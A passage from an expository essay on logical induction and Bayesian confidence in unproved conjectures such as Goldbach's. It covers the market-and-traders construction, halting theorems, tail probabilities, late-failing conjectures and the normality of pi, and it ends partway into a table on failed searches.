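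The algorithm then makes a copy of each trader k with a budget of b dollars, for every whole number b. It scales down any order that might break the budget, so the copy's net loss can never exceed b dollars in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so at least one of its copies has a budget large enough that its orders are never scaled down.

Next the algorithm merges all the copies into one large trader, giving copy (k, b) a weight of 2^(−k−b). The large trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If any copy could make unlimited gains, the large trader would too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most $2 on everything else. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the large trader from making unlimited gains.

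The algorithm chooses prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain. To show that such prices exist, consider a rule that starts with any set of prices for the sentences in the day's order, adds to each price the number of shares the large trader would buy at those prices (a negative number if it would sell), and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, so the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the large trader either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and none of these can make a profit in any world.

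If there is only one sentence and the trader orders 3 − 5p shares at price p, the unmoved price is 0.6, because the order is zero there. If the trader orders 2 − p shares instead, it buys at every price from 0 to 1. The unmoved price is then 1, and the trader pays $1 for a share that can never be worth more than $1.

An exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries sets of fractions one after another until it finds one at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. It posts those fractions as the prices for day n. Over all days the large trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

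Turing's argument about the halting problem rules out H but not this algorithm, because H had to answer yes or no and the algorithm can give a probability in between. Let Dₙ be a program that calculates the algorithm's own price on day n for the sentence "Dₙ halts", then halts if the price is below 50 cents and loops forever otherwise. Dₙ would loop forever at a price of 90 cents and halt at a price of 10 cents, so both prices would be badly wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for sentences of this kind the price on day n tends to 50 cents, and ends up so close to it that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it falls on.

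This would fail without the continuity condition, because a trader who bought "Dₙ halts" below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would make money at every possible price.

### What follows from the criterion

The paper lists 17 properties that other writers have wanted from a reasoner with limited time. The algorithm is designed to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten more follow from these two. The proofs show that if one of the ten failed, a trader could get rich by exploiting the algorithm.

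The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If the price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, making at least 20 cents per cycle. The limits obey the rules of probability, and they are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the axioms refute.

A much cruder method could achieve this by pricing every sentence at 0 until a proof turned up. But logical inductors also learn to predict theorems before anyone has proved them. Suppose an efficient program can write out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, whose proofs may be extremely long. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. To see why, consider a trader who buys a share whenever φₙ costs less than 95 cents on day n, waits for the proof and then looks for the next bargain. This trader never risks more than $1 and gains at least 5 cents each time,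 so there can only be finitely many bargains.

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true, and let φₙ be the statement "the even number 2^(2ⁿ) is the sum of two primes". Each φₙ is then a theorem, because a finite calculation proves it. By n = 100 the number has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, far beyond any search, but the probability the algorithm assigns to φₙ on day n still tends to 1. The even numbers can be chosen to grow as fast as we like.

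The algorithm also assigns probabilities to the digits of pi. An efficient trader can calculate the nth digit by day n, so the example needs digits at positions that grow much faster than n. If no efficient test can find a pattern in those digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 1/10. Gowers had to choose a suitable class of statements to get his probabilities, but here the competing traders in effect choose it. This theorem is also about an infinite list of statements, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the price of a statement about the trillionth digit on a given day. Once the prover settles that digit, the price will move to 0 or 1.

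### The halting theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about halting. Each concerns a list of programs q₁, q₂, q₃, … with inputs y₁, y₂, y₃, …, where an efficient algorithm can write out the nth program and input. The programs may take arbitrarily long to run.

- If every qₙ halts on yₙ, then Pₙ("qₙ halts on yₙ") tends to 1.
- If the axioms prove of every qₙ that it never halts on yₙ, then Pₙ("qₙ halts on yₙ") tends to 0.
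- If no qₙ halts on yₙ, whether or not the axioms can prove it, and f is any computable function, then Pₙ("qₙ halts on yₙ within f(n) steps") tends to 0.

The achievement is a single set of prices that satisfies all three theorems. A market could satisfy the first just by pricing everything at $1, and the other two just by pricing everything at $0.

The third theorem follows from the result about lists of theorems. If qₙ never halts, then "qₙ does not halt within f(n) steps" is a theorem, because a record of the program's first f(n) steps would prove it. The sentence stays short even when f(n) is too large to write out in digits, because it only names f and n. So its probability on day n tends to 1, although the prover may need enormously many more days to finish the run.

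The non-dogmatism theorem concerns the limiting probability P∞(φ) of a single sentence φ, which is less than 1 if the axioms do not prove φ and greater than 0 if they do not refute φ.

### Applying the theorems to the Goldbach search

Let G be the Goldbach search program from the first section. The programs in the list may all be the same, so let every qₙ be G. Suppose the conjecture is true, and let f be a fast-growing computable function such as f(n) = 10^(10ⁿ). The third theorem then implies that the credence on day n that G will halt within 10^(10ⁿ) steps tends to 0. An even faster-growing computable function would give the same result.

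The credence that G will ever halt depends on what Peano arithmetic can prove.

| Limiting credence in | Conjecture false | True and provable | True but unprovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "G halts within N steps", N fixed | 1 if N is large enough, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "G halts" | 1 | 0 | strictly between 0 and 1 |
| "G never halts" | 0 | 1 | strictly between 0 and 1 |

In the last column, suppose the limiting credence that G halts is 0.04. The limiting credence that it halts within any fixed number of steps, such as a million or 10^100, is 0. These values seem inconsistent, because if G halts, it must halt after some finite number of steps.

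The two theorems do not conflict, because one concerns halting within a stated limit and the other concerns a sentence that the axioms allow to be true in an unintended way. The limiting credences are spread over all the worlds consistent with the axioms, including those with the extra "numbers" from the last section. In some of these worlds, "G halts" is true because G "halts" after an extra number of steps, while "G halts within N steps" is false for every ordinary N. All of the 0.04 belongs to such worlds.

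Some search programs belong in the last column, though nobody knows whether the one for Goldbach's conjecture does. One that belongs there looks for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, like the program for ZFC in the first section. If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, a logical inductor using them will come to expect no contradiction within f(n) symbols, for any computable f, but its credence that there is no contradiction at all will tend to a value below 1. This remaining doubt depends on the axioms as well as the program. If the inductor used ZFC, which proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, its credence would tend to 1.

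The proof of non-dogmatism shows where the doubt comes from. Suppose the price of "G halts" tended to 0 although the axioms could not refute it. A trader with $1 could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on without running out of money. There would always be a plausible world in which all these shares paid $1, so the trader's net worth in that world would grow without limit. That counts as exploitation, so the price can't tend to 0. But if G never halts, the trader never collects anything, because all its profits are in worlds where G halts after an extra number of steps.

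Someone who wants to know what G will do on an actual computer has good reason to ignore such profits. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares instead paid out only when a proof appeared, the market would forecast what is provable. If the axioms could settle neither "G halts" nor "G never halts", neither share would ever pay, and both prices should sink to 0. Valuing shares in plausible worlds avoids this, because exactly one of the two sentences is true in each world and the pair is always worth $1.

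If the axioms do not prove φ, then P∞(φ) is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that depends on the inductor. This bound is further below 1 for sentences that are simpler to describe. Nobody has a useful value for C, so the bound does not give a number for Goldbach's conjecture.

### How a search moves the price

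In the limit, a logical inductor assigns probability 1 to every correct report that the first N cases contain no counterexample. Like the reasoner in Shalizi's argument, it therefore doesn't change its credence in the conjecture in response to such a report. A search that finds no counterexample can change that credence only at a finite stage, before the algorithm has learned the result.

On those days the algorithm recalculates the prices from the traders' orders and the longer list of theorems instead of applying Bayes's rule. Under Bayes's rule, the credence a reasoner expects to have after a search equals the credence before it, which is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6 in the three-state table from the last section. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for the algorithm. For any efficiently written list of sentences, the difference between the price of φₙ on day n and the algorithm's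 own expectation of a later price tends to 0. This rules out predictable price changes in the limit, but it does not determine how far a clean search should raise the credence in a single conjecture.

### Sawin and Demski's theorem

Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a true Π₁ statement, with every example eventually included, should approach certainty that the statement is true. By this standard, if G runs forever, the credence that it does should tend to 1, whether or not the axioms can prove it. Logical inductors fail this test, which is shown in the last column of the table.

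An algorithm can easily pass the test for Π₁ statements alone by giving each one a credence of 1 until it finds a counterexample. Passing is harder when the same algorithm also assigns credences to Π₂ statements, such as the twin prime conjecture. These have the form "for every x there is a y that passes this check".

In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a theorem about computable procedures whose credences converge to limits that satisfy some basic rules of probability. If such a procedure's limiting credence is 1 for every true Π₁ statement, then there are short true Π₂ statements whose limiting credences are as low as you like. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result.

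A self-referring sentence is enough to show why. Let Pₙ now stand for the credences of any such procedure. Because they are computable, Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence S in arithmetic that amounts to:

"For every N there is a day n after N on which Pₙ(S) is less than 1/10."

This is a Π₂ statement, because a computer can calculate Pₙ(S) for any given n. Suppose S is false. Then there is some day N after which the credence in S is always at least 1/10. Let A be this claim about that particular N. A is a true Π₁ statement, since a computer can check it for each later day, so the credence in A tends to 1. But A implies that S is false, so the credence in S must tend to 0, which contradicts A.

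So S is true. The credence in S is therefore below 1/10 on infinitely many days, and its limit is at most 1/10. In the limit, the procedure assigns a probability of at least 90 per cent to S being false, even though S is true.

The argument also works with any other positive number in place of 1/10. Using 1/N gives a true sentence whose limiting credence is exactly 0. Sound axioms cannot refute a true sentence, so the procedure has become certain of a negation that is both false and unprovable. A computable procedure of this kind therefore cannot be non-dogmatic and also become certain of every true Π₁ statement.

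*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows that there are probabilities on sentences that meet all of its requirements, including Gaifman's. But according to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski proved that the distribution it defines has no computable approximation.

Logical induction seems to make the better trade-off for questions about programs. Its permanent uncertainty about G concerns only halting after more steps than any ordinary number, and its uncertainty about halting within any limit that a user could compute eventually disappears. A procedure that became certain of every true Π₁ statement would instead make errors about Π₂ statements, which include real questions about ordinary numbers. However, S is an artificial sentence, and the theorem does not show that such a procedure would be wrong about twin primes.

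### Why nobody can use it to price Goldbach

The theorems about logical inductors describe how prices behave eventually. A market would still be a logical inductor if someone changed every price to 0 on day 23, or on any finite number of days. So meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee that a market's price for Goldbach's conjecture is reasonable today.

No logical inductor can have a computable rate of convergence that covers all theorems. Suppose a computable function took any sentence φ and any margin ε and returned a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price always exceeds 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a margin ε and a day after the guaranteed one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps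 the limiting price below 1, so only the second does. Taking φ to be "this program halts" would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. To keep the traders within their budgets, it has to check the combinations of true and false for all the sentences they have traded, and 100 unconnected sentences already have about 10³⁰ combinations. It then finds the prices by brute-force search through sets of fractions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use, but see them as an ideal with which to compare practical methods.

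The construction needs only a list of traders and a list of theorems, and it does not depend on polynomial time. Limiting the traders to n² steps makes the algorithm faster, but it then misses any pattern that takes more time to exploit.

A simpler approach starts with a prior over sentences and applies Bayes's rule to each theorem as someone proves it. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that this can go wrong even when every theorem is true. Suppose A and B are independent and each has a credence of 0.5. Learning that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had a credence of 0.25. The credence in A falls to 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and the credence in B rises to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. Someone who chooses which theorems to prove can therefore lower the credence in a statement by proving that it implies other statements, and raise it by proving that other statements imply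 it.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids this. It draws sentences at random one at a time, rejecting any that contradict those already drawn, and treats the result as the order in which sentences will be shown to be true. A sentence consistent with those already drawn always has at least its original chance of being drawn next, so its credence can never fall below that chance, whichever theorems are proved first. The credences also converge to a coherent distribution. But neither property ensures that the method will predict theorems before they are proved, which is the main attraction of logical induction.

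Even a fast logical inductor could not concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, because it does not choose which questions to think about. Corfield raised this point in the comments on Yuan's article, asking whether the source of a mathematician's reasoned belief in a conjecture isn't one of the most interesting parts of the subject. He quoted John Morgan's account of how experts had no consensus about the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. They then came to believe both, although the evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's.

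Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that the algorithm can learn from analogies. If an efficient program can write out two lists of hard statements, and matching entries are usually both true or both false, the probabilities the algorithm assigns to one list will come to reflect those it assigns to the other. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be written as two matching lists. Thurston's analogy doesn't look like one that can, because it connected a single famous conjecture to a wider theory. For a single conjecture, the theorems of logical induction guarantee only the value its probability will converge to.

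## What a long run of checked cases shows

Logical induction does not determine how confident anyone should be in Goldbach's conjecture today. To get a number, we have to return to Bayes's rule and choose a prior and a tail probability ourselves. The examples so far assumed a tail probability of 0.5. In a real search this probability depends on how far the program has gone, and two people who accept the same record of checked cases can choose very different values.

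### The posterior after N clean cases

Let p be the prior for a Goldbach-type conjecture, and suppose a program checks every case up to N and finds no counterexample. Write S(N) for the tail probability, the chance that the first counterexample is larger than N if the conjecture is false. Putting p and S(N) in place of the 0.6 and 0.5 in the first section's example gives the posterior:

P(C | no counterexample up to N) = p / (p + (1 − p) S(N)).

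A clean search up to N multiplies the odds against the conjecture by S(N). If the conjecture is false, its first counterexample is a finite number, so S(N) must fall towards 0 as N grows, though it can fall at any speed. As it falls, the posterior probability of the conjecture must rise towards 1.

The table compares three tails for Goldbach's conjecture, using N = 4 × 10¹⁸ and p = 0.5. Each tail equals 1 at N = 1.

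| S(N) | S at 4 × 10¹⁸ | Posterior | Posterior after searching a million times further | N needed for a posterior of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law: N^(−0.1) | 0.014 | 0.986 | 0.997 | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Logarithmic: 1/(1 + log₁₀ N) | 0.051 | 0.951 | 0.962 | 10⁹⁸ |
| Double logarithmic: 1/(1 + log₁₀(1 + log₁₀ N)) | 0.436 | 0.696 | 0.707 | about 10^(10⁹⁸) |

Every row uses the same two billion billion even numbers, but the posterior ranges from 0.70 to 0.99 depending on the tail. Searching a million times further changes it by about 0.01 in each row. If Goldbach's conjecture is false and its first counterexample lies beyond the present limit, the chance that a search ten times as long would find it is 21 per cent with the power law, 5 per cent with the logarithmic tail and just under 1 per cent with the double logarithmic tail.

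On the website AskPhilosophers, Heck (2017) told a reader that it is hard to see why checking cases should help unless you have some reason to believe that a counterexample must be "low". The formula requires only that you thought a counterexample might be low, because the credence rises whenever S(N) is below 1. How far it rises depends on p and S(N), which are both prior opinions. Corfield sees some truth in the complaint that everything in Bayesian accounts of science rests on the priors, and that an expert would find them enormously complicated to assign.

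Both numbers also have to be values someone would assign before learning the result of the search. If a mathematician gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.9 today, that figure already reflects the search, so using it as p would count the same evidence twice.

### Why a generalisation needs a prior of its own

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, is an older way of learning from repeated success that doesn't mention tails. It treats each case as a trial with the same unknown chance θ of success, and starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes in n trials, the probability that the next m trials all succeed is

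∫ θⁿ⁺ᵐ dθ / ∫ θⁿ dθ = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), with both integrals taken from 0 to 1.

For the Goldbach search, n is about 2 × 10¹⁸. With m = 1, the rule gives a chance of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ that the next even number fails. But the chance that the next 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers all pass is only 1/2, and as m grows without limit the probability falls to 0. The rule therefore gives the conjecture a probability of 0, however long the search. The conjecture is true only if θ is exactly 1, and an even spread over the interval gives every single value a probability of 0. Franklin points out that no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is 0.

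Around 1920, Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the general law a positive prior. Suppose θ = 1 gets a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/2 is spread evenly over the interval. If the law is false, a run of n successes has probability 1/(n + 1), so the posterior for the law is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same probability that Laplace gave for the next case alone.

Jaakko Hintikka made a similar repair in the 1960s to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which gave every generalisation over an infinite domain a probability of 0. Hintikka first divided the probability among statements about which kinds of thing exist, so "There are no even numbers above 2 that fail" gets a share of its own. He then divided the rest among particular patterns of success and failure.

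A positive prior is necessary, but the posterior still depends on the choice of tail. With Jeffreys's assumptions, the posterior for Goldbach's conjecture is 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, far higher than any in the table. His assumptions amount to choosing the tail 1/(n + 1), which falls much faster than the power law because the only alternative to the conjecture is that every even number has the same chance of failing. Exceptions of that kind would almost certainly have turned up early. Nothing in number theory suggests that exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture would be spread so evenly, as faulty bolts from a machine might be.

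### How surprising each success was

In 1954 George Pólya described several patterns of plausible reasoning in mathematics, and Gowers derives two of them from Bayes's rule. In both, A implies B and somebody finds that B is true. This makes A very much more credible if B was very improbable in itself, but only a little more credible if B was quite probable in itself. Gowers takes "in itself" to mean the probability of B if A is false, and S(N) plays this role in a search. If the credence in A starts at 0.5, learning that B is true raises it to 0.99 when that probability is 1 per cent, but only to 0.503 when it is 99 per cent.

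Gowers applies this to the news that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes. Someone with no mathematical experience may think that large primes are hard to find and that two are unlikely to add up to this number, so the news is good evidence to them for Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who knows how common primes are at that size expects such a pair to exist whether or not the conjecture is true, so the news hardly changes their mind.

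S(N) is the product of one probability for each case up to N, namely the probability that the case passes if the conjecture is false and all smaller cases have passed. With the logarithmic tail, the product over the numbers up to 1,000 is 0.25, and the remaining numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ multiply it by 0.2. Credence in the conjecture therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8 over the first thousand numbers, and to 0.95 over the rest.

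Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, proves that anyone who gives a generalisation a positive prior must eventually treat later cases as less of a test than earlier ones. The prior equals the product, over all the cases, of the reasoner's credence that each case passes given that the earlier ones have. If every credence were 0.999, the infinite product would be 0. For the prior to be positive, the credences must therefore approach 1, so the reasoner is already nearly certain that later cases will pass.

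The result is awkward for someone who thinks small numbers are especially poor evidence. Suppose that checking an initial block of numbers would raise their credence from 0.7 to only 0.701. If the rest of the number line is divided into infinitely many blocks, Paseau calculates that at most 248 of them can be more likely than the initial block to contain an exception, given that all earlier blocks pass. The infinitely many others must be at least as likely to pass as the initial block. But the theorem doesn't determine where most of the evidence lies, so a sceptic can accept it and hold that most lies beyond any number a computer will ever reach, as the double logarithmic tail implies.

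### Are the checked numbers a biased sample?

Gottlob Frege argued in 1884 that numbers are poorly suited to induction because a number's position in the series makes a difference, unlike position in space. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker developed this into an argument that checking cases gives a conjecture no support. In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, Baker restates the argument but withdraws its conclusion.

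In 2007, Baker called a number "minute" if we can write it in ordinary decimal notation, allowing exponents but not exponents of exponents. Every case anyone can check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are not. We know that size affects the properties of numbers. For example, every number from 200 to 300 has at most eight prime factors, but this isn't true of the hundred numbers after 10¹⁰, and primes and squares are also rarer there. So any sample we can check is biased, and Baker concluded that it should not count as evidence.

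Franklin accepts that the sample is biased but has two replies. Many useful inductions don't go as far as "all numbers". Someone who infers from the first million digits of pi that the second million will look equally patternless is still talking about small numbers. And a biased sample can still be worth something. Seeing only white swans in Europe gave people some reason to think that all swans were white, though less than a worldwide sample would have done. (Australia has black ones, so the example also shows how such an inference can go wrong.)

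Gowers replies that the objection has force only if there is reason to suspect that small numbers are unrepresentative, which varies from problem to problem. If he learned that the largest possible value of some simple property of networks with n points was n − 1 for every n up to 10, he might find that very convincing, because anything more complicated would almost certainly have shown up by then. For a problem like Goldbach's, he would want to check much further, because number theory contains patterns that fail only at very large numbers.

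Baker's original conclusion, that a search finding no counterexample gives a conjecture no support, was a strong one. Under the formula, it holds only if S(N) equals 1, which means a reasoner would have to be certain in advance that if the conjecture is false, every counterexample is larger than N. Bias is a good reason to think S(N) falls slowly, but it is hard to see how it could justify that certainty.

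Baker now thinks the bias helps. He compares it to testing a claimed limit on human strength by measuring a thousand professional athletes, who are unrepresentative but more likely than other people to break the limit. He argues that important properties, such as being prime, square or perfect, occur more often and in more unusual combinations among the numbers up to 1,000. Most of these properties also have their smallest instance there, and general claims tend to fail at extreme cases. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has to exclude 2, which is the smallest even number and the only even prime.

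On this view, passing every case up to 1,000 gives a conjecture modest support, perhaps enough to make it worth trying to prove. Baker allows exceptions. Only three numbers up to 1,000 are perfect (6, 28 and 496), so checking that they are even gives little evidence about perfect numbers in general. Another exception is the claim that no number is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways. Larger numbers have more cubes below them to combine, and the claim first fails at 87,539,319.

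Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, gives a reason to prefer a tail that falls quickly. The number 10 is the sum of two primes in 2 ways, 100 in 6 ways and 1,000 in 28 ways, and the count keeps rising despite fluctuations. If that continues, an exception is most likely to be small. The 2007 paper had already made this point, and Gowers adds that the counts closely match the predictions of a random model of the primes.

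A theorem can do even more by ruling out all large counterexamples. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point is the sum of three primes. As Paseau recounts, one of the first estimates of that point was 3^(3¹⁵), a number with nearly seven million digits. S(N) is 0 from there on, so checking every smaller odd number would have completed the proof. No computer could check that many, but later mathematicians lowered the limit, and Harald Helfgott finished the proof in 2013.

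### Whether such evidence can justify belief

In *The price of mathematical scepticism*, Levy (2022) holds that inductive evidence is never sufficient for mathematical belief. Only proof, intuition or a combination of the two is enough, and without them we should doubt a mathematical statement as we doubt that Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes. By doubting a statement, he means not believing it, rather than believing it false. He applies this even to the smallest even number that nobody had checked as of January 2022, 4.01 × 10¹⁸ + 4, and says that for all we know it is not the sum of two primes.

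Franklin defends this modest kind of conclusion, and it depends little on which of the three tails in the table is used. With each of them, the chance that the next even number after 4 × 10¹⁸ fails is between 5 × 10⁻²² and 7 × 10⁻²². People who disagree about whether the conjecture is 70 or 99 per cent likely can therefore agree almost exactly about the next case.

Levy could accept those figures and still refuse to believe. Someone with one ticket in an enormous lottery should be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers think the ticket holder shouldn't believe this outright before the draw. A rule about when to believe something doesn't determine what odds to accept, so it doesn't conflict with the posterior formula.

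His rule is harder to defend as an account of what mathematicians believe. He mentions but sets aside the objection that people trust proofs a computer or a colleague has checked, and that this trust is itself inductive. The objection matters because, as Franklin points out, nobody can follow the proof of every result they need to know, so mathematicians rationally rely on theorems that respected experts have approved.

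According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, the received view is that mathematics ideally has no room for anything but proof. In a later article, Paseau argues that justification without proof is pervasive in mathematics and perfectly respectable.

### Three conjectures that failed late

The logarithmic integral, ∫ dt/log t from 2 to x, is a good estimate of the number of primes up to x. For x = 1,000,000 it is about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. Beyond the first few numbers, the integral was larger in every table anyone calculated, and mathematicians long assumed it always would be. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the count of primes eventually exceeds the integral, and that the difference between them then changes sign infinitely often.

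His proof did not show where the first crossing occurs. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, it comes before 10^(10^(10³⁴)). According to Paseau, mathematicians now know that it comes no later than about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Computations have ruled out any crossing below 10¹⁹, so the first could lie anywhere in between.

In 1919 Pólya himself conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. For n = 10, exactly half of the numbers have an odd number: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. According to Baker, Pólya checked every n up to 1,500 before publishing. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that the conjecture fails for some n below e⁸³², or about 10³⁶¹. R. Sherman Lehman found a specific counterexample two years later, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka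 showed that the smallest is 906,150,257.

The Mertens conjecture, which Franz Mertens published in 1897 after checking numbers up to 10,000, involves a similar count. It considers only the numbers up to n that are not divisible by any square greater than 1, and subtracts how many of them have an odd number of prime factors from how many have an even number. Mertens conjectured that for n above 1 the difference always lies strictly between −√n and √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985, again without finding a counterexample. No counterexample exists up to 10¹⁶, and a bound from 2006 puts the first one below e^(1.59 × 10⁴⁰).

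A program that searched for an exception to any of these three claims would eventually halt. A search as long as the Goldbach one would have found a counterexample to Pólya's conjecture almost at once. It would have found no exception to the claim about primes, and might well have found none to the Mertens conjecture.

These cases count heavily against a tail that falls quickly, at least for claims of this type. If the first crossing for the primes is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, the probability of a delay at least that long was about 2 × 10⁻³² under the power law, 0.3 per cent under the logarithmic tail and 29 per cent under the double logarithmic one. Even if the crossing comes just after 10¹⁹, the probability of having to search that far was only 1.3 per cent under the power law. But these examples are famous because they failed late. Claims that fail at 15, such as "every odd number is either prime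 or square", never become famous conjectures, so we can't estimate how common late failures are from these three cases.

Late counterexamples support Baker's original argument less than one might expect. In 2007 he could find only one possible example of a claim that holds for every minute number and then fails. This was the crossing for the primes, and it relied on an old bound that Skewes proved without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. William D'Alessandro pointed out that the bound near 10³¹⁶ had since ruled out this example, because 10³¹⁶ is a minute number. Baker also denies that the failure of Pólya's conjecture undermines his new view, since good evidence can support a false claim. Pólya had reason to look for a proof after 1,500 successes, even though no proof existed.

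Franklin takes Littlewood's theorem as a warning that the Riemann hypothesis might have a very large counterexample even though it has no small ones, but he finds it very hard to say how strong the warning is.

The logarithmic integral exceeds the count of primes by about √x/log x on average, and the difference swings around that average. Littlewood showed that the swings sometimes reach order √x log log log x/log x, which is eventually large enough for the count of primes to exceed the integral. The failure came late because log log log x grows very slowly. It is about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and only about 1.9 at 10³¹⁶.

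Experts also had theoretical reasons to doubt Pólya's conjecture before anyone refuted it. According to Baker, it implies that certain numbers connected to the zeros of the zeta function satisfy simple linear relations, which mathematicians thought unlikely. Someone who knew this should have started with a lower prior and allowed for a late exception. The margin for Goldbach's conjecture is the number of ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes, and it has grown as far as anyone has looked. This growth is a much better reason than the length of the search to expect any exception to be early.

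### A hundred million digits of pi

A much larger number can obscure the same difficulty. Franklin cites a 2018 study in which Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tested whether pi is normal. They found the first 100 million decimal digits 1.86 × 10³⁰ times more likely if pi is normal than if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio, called a Bayes factor, gives the posterior odds. Franklin reports their argument that pi is a perfect case for appreciating the Bayesian perspective in mathematics, and adds that the final conclusion depends on the choice of priors.

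"Not normal" is too vague to give the digits a probability, so the calculation needs a specific alternative. The published figure fits one in which each digit has its own fixed frequency, every set of ten frequencies adding up to 1 is equally likely in advance, and the digits are otherwise independent. If the digits 0 to 9 occur n₀, n₁, …, n₉ times among n digits, the Bayes factor against this alternative is

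(n + 9)! / (9! × n₀! × n₁! × … × n₉! × 10ⁿ).

In the first 100 million decimal places of pi, the rarest digit is 5, with 9,993,478 occurrences, and the most common is 4, with 10,003,863. Putting all ten counts into the formula gives 1.86 × 10³⁰.

Most of the alternative's probability is on frequencies that are far from equal, such as 30 per cent sevens, and a few thousand digits are enough to dismiss those. Frequencies very close to equal are much harder to dismiss. If 9 had a long-run frequency of 10.001 per cent, we would expect about 1,000 extra 9s in 100 million digits, but ordinary random variation in that count is about 3,000, so we could hardly distinguish this bias from none.

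The test also covers only part of normality. As Gowers defines it, a number is normal if every block of digits occurs as often as it would in a random sequence, so that 137 makes up one in a thousand of the three-digit blocks. The Bayes factor depends only on how often each single digit occurs. The repeating decimal 0.01234567890123456789… is not normal, since 137 never occurs in it, but each digit makes up exactly a tenth of its first 100 million places. Its Bayes factor is about 7 × 10³¹, nearly 40 times as large as pi's.

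The test also cannot detect an irregularity that begins after the checked digits. Gowers notes that nobody has proved that the digits of pi don't eventually consist only of 0s and 1s. He finds it very hard to believe that they do, because he cannot imagine a reason for a pattern to start so late. But suppose the alternative to normality is that the digits behave like a random sequence for the first 100 million places and only then turn into 0s and 1s. Both hypotheses give the observed digits the same probability, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the 100 million digits do not change the odds.

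## What an unsuccessful partial search shows

A program can test Goldbach's conjecture on every even number up to a limit because the even numbers come in order and each test is quick. Many other conjectures are about objects such as networks, systems of polynomials or arrangements of points, and even at modest sizes there are far too many of these objects for a computer to try them all. A searcher tries the candidates that look promising, or picks some at random, and eventually gives up. Such a search can miss a counterexample that is no bigger than the candidates it tried.

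### Detection probability

The detection probability of a search, written d, is the probability that it would have found a counterexample if the conjecture were false. For a prior of p, the posterior is given by the last section's formula, with 1 − d in place of the tail probability S(N):

P(C | the search finds nothing) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose p is 0.9. A failed search with d = 0.5 raises the credence to about 0.947, and one with d = 0.99 raises it to about 0.999. If d is only 0.01, the credence rises to 0.901, however much computer time the search took.

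For a random search, d depends on how common counterexamples are. If they make up a fraction q of the candidates and a program draws k candidates at random, it misses them all with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so d = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A large k brings d close to 1 as long as q is above zero. But if the program draws from a class that contains no counterexamples, d is 0 for every k. The searcher usually doesn't know which case applies.

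### Ten attempts by the same method

Suppose ten groups have each searched for a counterexample, and each had a 0.2 probability of finding one if it existed. If the outcomes of their searches were independent, the probability that all ten would miss an existing counterexample would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

However, the groups have probably read the same papers and tried similar ideas. Suppose that if the conjecture is false, there is a 25 per cent chance that their shared method can reach a counterexample. If it can, each group has an 80 per cent chance of finding one. Each group's detection probability is still 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, but the probability that at least one of the ten finds a counterexample is at most 0.25.

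| Failed searches | Combined d | Credence, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
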